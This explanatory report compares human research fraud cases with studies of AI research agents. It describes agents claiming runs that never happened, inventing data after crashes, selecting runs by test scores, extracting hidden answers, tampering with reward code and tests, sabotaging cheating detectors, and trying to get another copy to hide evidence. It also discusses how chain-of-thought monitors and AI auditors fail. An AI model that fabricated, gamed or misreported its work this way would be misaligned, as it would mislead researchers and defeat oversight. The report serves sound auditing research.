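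The other, a 2018 paper on rituals and dieting, reported that women who arranged their food in a pattern before eating consumed about 200 fewer calories a day. Schroeder had overseen this experiment herself. When she checked the original records, she found nine women who had performed the ritual but were listed in the spreadsheet as controls, and six controls who were listed as having performed it. Once she corrected the labels, the effect disappeared.

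The errors had a suspicious pattern. Of the 43 women who performed the ritual, the six who ate the most were all among the nine moved to the control group. Mislabelling nine of the 43 at random would produce this about once in 73,000 times. Schroeder denies changing any labels. She thinks that undergraduate assistants most likely became confused while recruiting participants and later reassigned some of them in the way that seemed right. Engber found this plausible but not fully convincing, since on most days the assistants had only a handful of participants to deal with. He also suggested to her that she might have altered the data herself early in her career. She said she couldn't refute that but knew the truth.

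The project's questionnaire alone would probably not have uncovered either problem, because its questions covered who had collected the data and whether the data were still available, not whether the data looked genuine. Schroeder found the problems by examining the data. Correction was slow even though the authors cooperated. They requested the 2016 paper's retraction in August 2023, and the journal retracted it in October 2024, after what Schroeder described as hundreds of hours of work. She told Engber that everyone could have examined their own papers this way, but people hadn't.

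## Tests and incident reports of AI research agents that fabricate results

Schroeder had to reconstruct her experiments from records several years old. An AI research agent usually leaves an execution log, in which the computing system records what the agent ran and what came out. Most published tests concern machine-learning research, where the experiments are computer programs, so the results may not apply to agents that work with survey answers or laboratory measurements.

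Agents misreport research in several ways. An agent may claim to have run something it never ran, or invent data and results, either of which would be fabrication if a human did it knowingly. It may report only its favourable runs, which in a human would usually be a questionable research practice. It may also engage in what researchers call specification gaming, which means satisfying the literal wording of a goal while defeating its purpose, for example by finding the answers to a test instead of solving the problems. These behaviours can overlap. An agent that writes a high accuracy figure directly into its code is both gaming a score and inventing a result.

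The rubric in *RIDAR* (2026), a paper on monitoring research agents, classifies a result as fabricated if the work described has no execution record, and as manipulated reporting if the work took place but the records contradict the description. Unlike the American misconduct rule, neither definition mentions intent, so an auditor can apply both from the records alone.

### Claims about work that never happened

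In April 2025 Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, about an OpenAI model. The model often claimed to have run Python programs to get its answers. The researchers knew this was false because the model had no tool for running code in the conversations they studied. In one conversation it claimed to have run the code on a laptop outside the chat and copied the numbers across. The researchers found these claims by reading transcripts, which other AI models helped produce and search.

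Some of the claims came after users asked how o3 had reached an answer. Transluce suggested that the model did not have access to its reasoning from earlier in the conversation, so it may have made up a plausible account of what it had done.

Those were chats, but research agents make similar claims. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a 2025 experiment called EviBound in which an agent claimed success on all eight of its tasks, but the experimenters could verify none of those successes. Only written instructions governed this agent, and the gap between claimed and verified successes closed only when the experimenters built verification into the system. Eight tasks are few, but if each claim had an independent 50% chance of being true, the chance of none passing a reliable check would be one in 256.

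### Invented results

*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) gave ten machine-learning research proposals to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running on the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent had to write the code and run the experiments on a working computer with four graphics processors. In eight of the ten tasks, it reported results from synthetic or placeholder data instead of from the experiment. With so few tasks, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

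The logs show that this often happened after the agent's code crashed or the agent couldn't get the software it needed to work. Instead of stopping or reporting the failure, the agent generated simulated results and carried on, even when explicitly instructed not to fabricate results.

An AI judge caught one such case by reading the code, while a human reviewer noticed that the paper's R² scores, which measure how well a model's predictions fit the data, were unrealistic. Another reviewer pointed out that the paper reported a score of 0.65 for random sampling, which should score about 0.5. Stapel's reviewers could have questioned his implausibly large effects in the same way. The AI judge found more cases than the human reviewers because it also had the code and the logs.

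Simulated data are legitimate if a paper labels them as such, so Chen and colleagues ran a second analysis that looked specifically for results an agent had fabricated or experiments it had never performed. They examined ten papers by their own agent and ten by AI Scientist v2, a publicly available system that automates research from idea to paper. More than half of their own agent's papers contained faked results, as did nearly all of AI Scientist v2's. Similar numbers described methods that weren't in the code, such as a training technique the agent had never implemented.

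Human annotators confirmed these findings, but they worked from evidence that two AI judges had picked out. They would probably have missed an invented result that both judges overlooked, so the true counts may be higher.

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) describes a test in which very good results were impossible. The researchers created an artificial sorting task and secretly reversed a random 20% or 30% of the correct answers in the test data. Even a perfect method would disagree with the reversed answers, so it could not honestly score much above 80% or 70%. A score well above that limit would be suspect for the same reason as Schön's transistors, which appeared to break a physical limit on switching.

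Researchers ran AI Scientist v2 and another system, Agent Laboratory, 20 times each. AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy three times and 97.48% once. In five of its runs, it used only part of the supplied data or made up a data set. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs. Neither of the resulting papers disclosed this, and some of AI Scientist v2's papers didn't either.

Luo and colleagues discovered this partly by chance. They had designed the test to check whether the systems used the test answers during training, and neither system did.

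### Gaming the score

METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, couldn't reliably measure the ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so much. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take humans between a few minutes and a day. METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden code that spelled out the expected answer, and in another it obtained information about hidden tests.

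METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. It normally estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the answer depended almost entirely on how it scored the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
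| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust and warns that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The Decoder reported that METR had found similar behaviour in about 1–2% of test cases with o3. That comparison suggests the problem has grown, but differences in instructions and detection may account for some of the apparent increase.

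OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result, and the findings are unflattering to OpenAI. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that OpenAI also acknowledges the model's cheating and fabrication in its own documentation.

METR's tasks are mostly programming problems with a right answer. *DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) came closer to ordinary research. It gave agents 48 published machine-learning papers, with their code and data, and asked them to improve on the published result. It tested two models, each with two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work). The simpler scaffold, Modular, let the model work step by step. The other, ARG, explored several possible solutions and went back when one failed.

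| Model and scaffold | Gaming in 6-hour runs (192 runs each) | Gaming in 12-hour runs (96 runs each) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, Modular | 33.3% | 47.9% |
| GPT-5, Modular | 10.9% | 9.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, ARG | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5, ARG | 0% | 0% |

Automated checks looked for signs of gaming, such as results written directly into the code, missing copies of the trained model, and training records that showed no learning. Another AI model then read the full log of each run. Moukpe and colleagues did not measure how often these checks raised false alarms or missed real gaming, so some gaming may have occurred even where they reported none.

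The difference between the scaffolds is still striking, and Moukpe and colleagues, who designed ARG, don't know what caused it. An agent that makes real progress may have less reason to cheat, but this can't be the whole explanation, because in the 12-hour runs Claude succeeded slightly less often with ARG (19.8%) than with Modular (22.9%).

### Reporting only the favourable runs

Machine-learning researchers normally choose between methods using one set of data and keep a separate test set for a single final check. If they instead choose the method that scores best on the test set, its reported score will be too high. Suppose 20 methods are all truly 70% accurate, and a researcher tries each on 1,000 test examples. Chance will typically shift each score by about 1.4 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 72.7% on average.

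An agent can run 20 methods much faster than a person can, so this bias could become a bigger problem as agents do more research. Luo and colleagues tested for it by giving each system sets of five completed experiments and recording which one it chose as the best. At first, the experiments that did well on the training and validation data also did well on the test data. They then reversed the test scores and left everything else unchanged. A system that ignored the test scores would have made the same choices both times.

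| Experiment the system chose | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 49.0% |

Each column covers 200 trials. After the reversal, AI Scientist v2 chose the experiment with the worst training and validation results almost half the time, because that experiment now had the best test score. The systems' developers had given the selection step access to the test results, so much of the fault lies in the design. A reader of the finished paper could not tell that the system had used test scores to choose the experiment.

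### Agents that reported their failures

At least one test did not find misreporting. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days and $3,000 for model usage, and the papers' original authors then reviewed its work.

The researchers read the logs and all the code, and found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to get a more attractive result. The agents dropped their ambitious initial claims when the evidence went against them. In one run, a follow-up experiment seemed to reverse the agent's negative finding, but the agent checked the statistics and found an error.

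Helper agents under the main agents did misreport or make up results five times. The main agents had instructions to double-check this work and caught all five cases, so none reached the final papers. Before the runs, seven of 11 colleagues of the experimenters had predicted that the agent would cherry-pick results or search for a favourable analysis, and four had expected it to misreport or lie about an experiment.

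The agent reported its experiments accurately, but the original authors rejected both papers. One of them criticised the agent for trying a few unsuccessful methods and then concluding that none could work, a much stronger claim than its experiments supported.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had cheated so often in METR's tests, and it also reported a negative finding instead of inventing a positive one. This was a single run, but it suggests the same model may behave quite differently depending on the task. METR's tasks had hidden tests and answers for the model to find, whereas an open-ended research question has no answer key. The agents also knew that someone would review their papers, which may have made them more careful.

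### Error, reward and intent

A false report may be a simple error, or the agent may have learned to produce whatever earns a high score. One way to tell these apart is to change only the agent's incentive. Luo and colleagues did this by reversing the test scores, and the systems' choices changed with the scores.

Other choices that looked suspicious turned out to be arbitrary. Luo and colleagues gave Agent Laboratory two equally valid measures of accuracy and arranged the data so that one would look worse. When a particular measure came first in the instructions, the system followed the order of the list and reported only that measure in all 20 runs, whether or not it was the more flattering. Similarly, in one of the runs where Agent Laboratory made up its own data, it did so to speed up the work, according to the log, and the reported accuracy was only 66%, below the 70% that an honest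 method could have reached.

The evidence on AI Scientist v2's choice of data sets is more ambiguous. When it could see the best previous score on each data set, it chose from the easiest fifth 47% of the time, compared with 18% when it couldn't. It may have been looking for easy successes, or it may have taken a high previous score as a sign that a data set was reliable.

Even if a model fabricates results because training rewarded it for doing so, it may not have meant to deceive anyone. Training strengthens whatever behaviour has earned high scores, so a model could learn to fill gaps with plausible numbers without planning to mislead. Chen and colleagues suspect that Claude Code had learned to favour complete-looking output over correct output. The logs support the claim that it invented results after a crash, but they can't show what it had learned in training.

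Agents ignore instructions even when they gain nothing by it, so Claude Code's disregard for the instruction not to fabricate may be less incriminating than it looks. Kirgis and colleagues' agents, for example, wrote papers that exceeded the page limit, which would have led a conference to reject them without review.

Concealment is better evidence that a model has, in some sense, registered that its behaviour is forbidden. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR also found that the model discussed the test environment in its written reasoning. This evidence makes it unlikely that all of its cheating was accidental, though it doesn't settle whether a model can intend something in the way a person does.

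### Whether small cheating leads to worse

Survey data can't show whether human researchers progress from questionable practices to fabrication, but AI developers can control the order in which a model learns to cheat. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways. It could earn a high score on the early tasks by flattering the user, and on a later one by altering a checklist to make unfinished work look finished.

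The researchers then gave the model access to the code that calculated its own reward, which they had never trained it to change. It rewrote the code to increase its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%. In seven of those, it also altered the tests that might have revealed the change. A comparison model that had not been trained on gameable tasks never tampered with its reward in 100,000 trials. At the trained model's rate, about 137 cases would be expected in that many trials, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

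This is direct evidence that a model that learns minor gaming can progress to more serious gaming, though rarely. The conditions were highly artificial, because the researchers built every task to be easy to game and gave the model access to the reward code. When they retrained the model not to game the early tasks, it tampered less often but didn't stop completely.

A second Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), used more realistic tasks. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. They then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training programme, chosen because a model could cheat on them. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways they had not trained. When they asked it to help write software for detecting this kind of cheating,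 it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

In another version of the experiment, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still learned to cheat, but the other misbehaviour largely disappeared. The spread of misbehaviour therefore depended on what the model had learned about whether cheating was allowed, as well as on practice at cheating. The experiment was artificial in how the model learned to cheat, since the researchers had supplied the methods and picked the vulnerable tasks.

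Both studies support a version of the gradual account for AI models, but neither measured whether a model went on to invent research results. They also concern changes over the course of training, so they don't show whether an agent's conduct gets worse during a single project. Claude Sonnet 4 had a higher gaming rate in longer runs, but Moukpe and colleagues could not tell whether the extra time caused the increase or whether the gaming followed failed attempts.

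### How well the checks work

In most of these cases, evaluators found the problem by comparing what an agent reported with its code or logs. To measure how much this helps, Luo and colleagues assembled 200 examples for each of four research flaws, half with the flaw and half without, and asked an AI model to identify the flawed ones. The model was right 51% of the time, about chance, when it had only the finished paper, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

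That is a large improvement, but the model still missed 22% of the flawed examples and wrongly flagged 30% of the sound ones. If 100 of every 1,000 papers had a flaw, a check this accurate would catch 78 of them and flag 270 sound papers. The researchers planted some of the flaws, and planted flaws may be easier or harder to spot than the ones agents produce on their own.

AI judges can also disagree badly. Chen and colleagues had two of them rate the soundness of the same papers on a ten-point scale. Google's Gemini gave AI Scientist v2's papers an average of 5.0 and those by Chen and colleagues' own agent 2.0. Anthropic's Claude gave them 2.4 and 5.6, respectively.

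Another method is to rerun the agent's code. *Beyond the Text* (2026) describes a system that first checks whether the code matches the paper's claims and then runs it. It does both because a program can work perfectly and still not be the experiment the paper describes. Rerunning the code can expose a reported number that it never produced. But if the program generates fake data, rerunning it may produce the same fake results, so someone also has to check where the data came from.

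*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) reports using a separate AI agent to search research logs for incorrect claims and prohibited internet downloads. The quality of the records affected the audits' accuracy, which was lower on two other systems. One of these left only an unstructured folder of logs, code and results.

As with human fraud, every rate in these studies includes only detected cases. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehaviour. METR said it might worry more if future models appeared to misbehave much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection.

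## What the human cases imply for auditing research agents, and where the comparison fails

People exposed the human frauds in several ways, each with a rough counterpart for research agents, though some counterparts are much better supported than others.

| How people exposed human fraud | Counterpart for research agents | Support for the counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague reports a suspicion | Another agent, or the agent's own written reasoning, reveals a problem | Some evidence, with serious limits |
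| Investigators compare published data with the originals | An auditor compares a report with the execution log | Good experimental evidence |
| Readers find the same data in different papers | An auditor compares many reports by one agent | Mostly analogy |
| Other laboratories repeat the study | An auditor reruns the code | Some evidence, but a rerun can reproduce fake data |
| Journalists question insiders and have samples tested | Outside evaluators examine the model and its records | A few cases |

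In a system of several agents, one agent can act somewhat like a colleague who reports misconduct. The main agents in Kirgis and colleagues' tests caught their helpers' false reports, but they had been told to check. The junior researchers who reported Stapel acted on their own initiative, and the tests don't show whether an agent would do the same.

The best-supported way to audit a research agent is to compare its report with its log. In *DiscoveryAgent*, researchers took 50 claims from an agent's research on classifying stars, altered 25 to exaggerate the results, and asked an AI auditor to find the altered ones. The auditor's F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when the auditor misses false claims or flags true ones, was 0.965 with the full research record but only 0.268 with the report alone. Similarly, in Gino's case, Data Colada could only suspect alterations before the Qualtrics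 file was available. Simmons showed that the file revealed them row by row.

The researchers also gave eight people an hour to find planted errors in a paper by their agent. Four had only the paper and the code, and found an average of 0.25 planted errors each. The other four also had the full records and an AI auditor to search them, and found an average of 3.5 each. The groups were tiny, and the test doesn't show how much of the difference came from the records and how much from the auditor. Still, the results suggest that publishing code is not enough. Both experiments used planted errors and the researchers' own system, so errors that agents make by themselves may be harder to find.

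Only indirect evidence supports auditing an agent by comparing many of its reports. Luo and colleagues asked Agent Laboratory to choose four data sets from a list of 20. In 82.4% of 945 runs it chose the first four on the list, whatever the order. A random choice would pick those four about once in 4,845 runs. A reader of any single paper would have seen nothing odd about the choice, just as readers of one Schön paper couldn't know that its curve appeared in another. This was an arbitrary habit rather than fabrication, so it doesn't show that comparing reports would also expose invented data.

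Rerunning an agent's code can provide much stronger evidence than a human replication. With the same code, data and seed (the starting number for a program's random choices), a rerun should give nearly the same result. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 agent reports contain fabricated results, and half of those fail a rerun because their programs never produced the reported numbers. If only 1% of honest reports fail, about ten fabricated and ten honest reports will fail, so a report that fails has a roughly 50% chance of being fabricated. That chance was 2.5% in the earlier example of a field where most honest replications fail.

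But outsiders often can't do this. *Autonomous Research Agents* found that 83% of 24 research systems had released their code, but only 38% had released the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

Outside evaluators have some of the advantages that journalists had in Hwang's case. Transluce and METR, for example, found misbehaviour in OpenAI's models. But METR depends on developers for access to unreleased models and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its findings, whereas the television network MBC did not need Hwang's permission to broadcast.

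### Records the agent cannot edit

In Gino's case, the computer automatically created some of the most informative records. Simonsohn describes an activity log from Gino's work laptop. According to Harvard's expert, the log shows that someone opened the laptop at 5:31 pm on 23 September 2023, inserted a USB drive a minute later and copied the disputed spreadsheet from the drive 18 seconds after that.

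The expert says someone backdated the file, which Gino denies. If the expert is right, the file's date was easy to change, but the log and Harvard's 2021 copy of the laptop exposed the change. To protect an agent's execution log in the same way, the computing system should write it somewhere the agent can't alter, and someone else should keep copies. If an agent can edit its own log, auditors have to rely on whatever it leaves intact, as the Bell Labs committee relied on whatever Schön had not deleted.

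A complete log can still be hard to use. In *DiscoveryAgent*'s experiment, one altered claim from another system's research raised a coverage figure from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the summary they found only pointed to another file with the true figure. In records from a third system, all three auditors missed that a report no longer included a warning about using the same data to choose and evaluate a model. The evidence was in the records but scattered across several experiments.

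*Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) argues that records should link each claim to the files and data behind it, because a log of the agent's actions is not enough. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) adds that checking a claim should take far less effort than producing it. It cites evaluators who spent hours tracing one agent's code and logs to work out what the agent had actually optimised. It defines a system as not auditable if reviewers have to rerun experiments to check the system's claims. That standard is useful for routine checks, but a link to a data file doesn't show that the data are genuine, so auditors still need to rerun some experiments.

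Another lesson is to keep data production separate from analysis. Stapel supplied his collaborators with data and knew which results they wanted. In Hwang's laboratory, the people who wanted the DNA to match also controlled the samples. An agent that analyses an experiment should receive read-only data from a system it doesn't control.

Permissions are more reliable than instructions for preventing an agent from seeing or altering data. The agent in *DiscoveryAgent* was instructed not to download the test data, but it did so while building a model to predict the effects of protein mutations. An audit identified the round of research in which this happened. The researchers restored a version saved before the download, blocked the relevant web addresses and restricted access to files. Later audits found no further access to the test data. Such restrictions can keep an agent away from data,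 but they don't help if the system that supplies the data fabricates it.

### How many audits it takes

Rerunning every experiment would be expensive, so auditors may have to check a random sample. Suppose an agent fabricates a share *f* of its studies, and an audit of a fabricated study has a chance *s* of exposing it. One random audit then catches a fabrication with probability *fs* and fails to catch one with probability 1 − *fs*. If auditors check *k* studies, the chance of at least one catch is

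1 − (1 − *fs*)^*k*.

Levelt and his fellow chairs counted 55 fraudulent papers among Stapel's 137 publications, so *f* was about 0.4. If every audit of a fraudulent paper had exposed it, five random audits would have had a 92% chance of catching at least one. In practice, the chance would have been lower because audits can miss fraud. Drenth's committee, for example, had no data files and could not establish fraud in any paper.

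Rare fabrication takes far more audits to detect:

| Share of studies fabricated | Audits for a 95% chance of a catch, if each audit of a fabricated study succeeds | Audits for a 95% chance of a catch, if half succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (Stapel) | 6 | 14 |
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 2% | 149 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

The formula ignores false alarms, which can be a bigger burden than the audits themselves. Suppose an auditor detected fabrication as accurately as Luo and colleagues' AI auditor detected other research flaws, catching 78% of flawed studies but also flagging 30% of sound ones. If 2% of studies were fabricated, 191 audits would give a 95% chance of catching at least one. On average, those audits would flag about three fabricated studies and 56 sound ones, and someone would have to investigate all of them.

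The formula also assumes that auditors choose studies at random, that the agent can't tell which studies they will check, and that each audit has an independent chance of success. Independence is the most doubtful assumption. Suppose an agent always fabricates in the same way, and there is a 50% chance that the audit method can detect that kind of fabrication at all. If 2% of the agent's studies are fabricated, 300 audits will have about a 50% chance of catching one, not the 95% the formula gives, and further audits will add almost nothing. Auditors would then do better to add a different kind of check than to repeat the same one.

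Clean audits also can't show that an agent never fabricates. If each audit has a 50% chance of exposing a fabricated study, 299 clean audits in a row are good evidence that the agent fabricates less than 2% of its studies. An agent that fabricates 2% of its studies will have 200 fabricated ones among 10,000, and 299 random audits would catch about three of them on average. Auditing a small random sample can therefore reveal that an agent is unreliable, but it will miss most of the fabrications, so a confirmed fabrication should prompt auditors to examine everything the agent has produced, as the Dutch committees did with Stapel.

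### Whether to trust an agent's written reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer or act. This text, called a chain of thought, can reveal a plan that the final report leaves out. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites OpenAI's handling of a 2026 incident in which its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI said its system for monitoring written reasoning would probably have caught the activity if the system had been running.

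A model's written reasoning doesn't always describe how it reached its answer. The model may settle on an answer and then write a plausible justification for it. Writing may also help the model compute an answer even if the words don't describe the computation. Or the model may encode information in its word choice that an ordinary reader can't see. Researchers can test for the first problem by checking whether the reasoning mentions something shown to have influenced the answer, but no single test detects all three.

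Recent disclosures suggest that written reasoning is becoming less dependable as evidence. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models. Astra could also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning, and had more control over what it wrote. Anthropic reported a slight increase in such control for Claude Mythos 5.1. Google DeepMind said that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its earlier models, but its reasoning was still legible and showed no spontaneous concealment.

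Most of these findings come from the developers' own private tests. The companies use different methods, so their results can't be used to rank the models. A model that can control its written reasoning won't necessarily use that ability to mislead. But Davies and Bearman warn that penalising a model for what it writes can make the problem worse. The model may then learn to leave its bad intentions out of the text and misbehave anyway.

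One recommendation is that developers give qualified outsiders access to their models' raw reasoning to check the companies' claims. Several developers have already shared internal models and their unedited reasoning with METR for a pilot risk assessment.

An agent's written reasoning is most useful to an auditor as a lead. If the agent writes that it will fill a gap with invented numbers, the auditor knows what to look for in the log. The absence of such a statement is only weak evidence that the numbers are real. Similarly, Stapel's list of fraudulent papers helped the committees, but they also found fraud in papers he had not listed.

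### Where the comparison fails

Agents are easier to audit than people in some ways. Auditors can save an agent's working files and rerun its work from an earlier stage, but nobody could return to the day of an experiment that Stapel claimed to have run in a school. A computing system can also log every command an agent runs, while no university records everything its researchers do.

Reputation is also a less useful safeguard for agents than for scientists. Scientists build a reputation over years, and colleagues use it to decide how closely to check their work. An agent may fabricate results on its first task, as some did in the tests described earlier. A developer can also replace the underlying model overnight, so a good record with one version is weak evidence about the next. It therefore makes sense to audit an agent heavily at the start and again after each change of model.

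After the Hwang affair, John Brauman argued that scrutiny can deter fraud. That depends on people fearing the consequences, and an agent also has no career to protect. Audits could influence an agent if developers used the results in training, but the agent might then learn to avoid only the kinds of fabrication that auditors detect.

More seriously, an AI auditor may share the agent's weaknesses. When one person commits fraud, colleagues can bring different knowledge and interests to the same data. Copies of one model have the same training, and even different models tend to make similar mistakes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Kohli in which nine advanced AI judges from seven model families together provided only about as much information as two independent judges.

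Using a different model as the auditor may help somewhat. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared the problems that pairs of AI reviewers found in the same work. The overlap was 52% when both reviewers used the same model and 37–46% when they used different ones. With less overlap, a second reviewer adds more findings, though some of them may be false alarms.

Findings conflict on how much switching developers helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer made more similar errors than models from different ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studied AI judges choosing between pairs of responses, found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. Even a different type of system may not be independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language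 models repeated nearly all the confident errors of another kind of AI judge.

The problem may also grow as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. None of these studies measured how often AI auditors miss the same fabricated research, so the size of the effect there is unknown, but it could be large. If two auditors each miss 22% of fabricated studies, about 5% will get past both when their errors are independent, and 22% will when they always miss the same ones.

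Data fabricated by an AI model may also lack the crude signs that exposed human fraud, such as Schön's repeated noise or the two fonts in the insurance file. An agent can generate fresh random numbers as easily as it can copy old ones. Kohane's informal trial, in which an AI program eventually produced data that passed its own checks, also suggests that such signs may be absent.

Some generated data are still easy to recognise. Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, had a language model write programs to simulate measurements from an electrical circuit. Resistance should equal voltage divided by current, but instrument errors make real measurements deviate slightly. In the real experiment, the typical deviation was about 0.006 ohms. In the generated data it was some 100 trillion times smaller, which suggests that the program had calculated one quantity from the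 others. Schön's data were suspiciously exact in a similar way.

Kimuya and colleagues conclude that language models can't generate valid data for experiments unlike those in their training. One circuit is too little evidence for such a broad claim. A program that added separate noise to each measurement would also pass this test.

Fabricated results can look convincing to people while still containing statistical clues. Huang, Peng and Qu (*TAB-AUDIT*, 2026) used AI models to write language technology papers with invented tables of results. Three doctoral students tried to tell 25 invented tables from 25 real ones and scored 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

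A statistical detector scored 0.987 on whole papers. One of its main signals was that invented tables had conventional headings but numbers unusual for tables of that kind. Its score fell to 0.883 on papers from a newer model absent from its training data. A detector like this could help editors choose papers to examine, but its accuracy may keep falling as models change.

One reply to these objections is that the comparison concerns the checks, not the motives. Physicists could see that the noise in Schön's curves matched without knowing why he had reused a curve. One test of this reply is whether each check still works when the fabricator is a machine. Comparing a report with its original records still works, as the experiments by Luo and colleagues and in *DiscoveryAgent* show. Rerunning code also works if someone checks where the data came from.

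The reply is less convincing for checks that depend on how people behave, such as deterrence, which requires a fear of being caught, and whistleblowing, which requires someone willing to speak up. Peer review by other AI models works only if the reviewers make different mistakes from the author, and the evidence so far suggests that they often make the same ones. The human cases are therefore a better guide to which records auditors should keep than to how far auditors can rely on one AI system to judge another.
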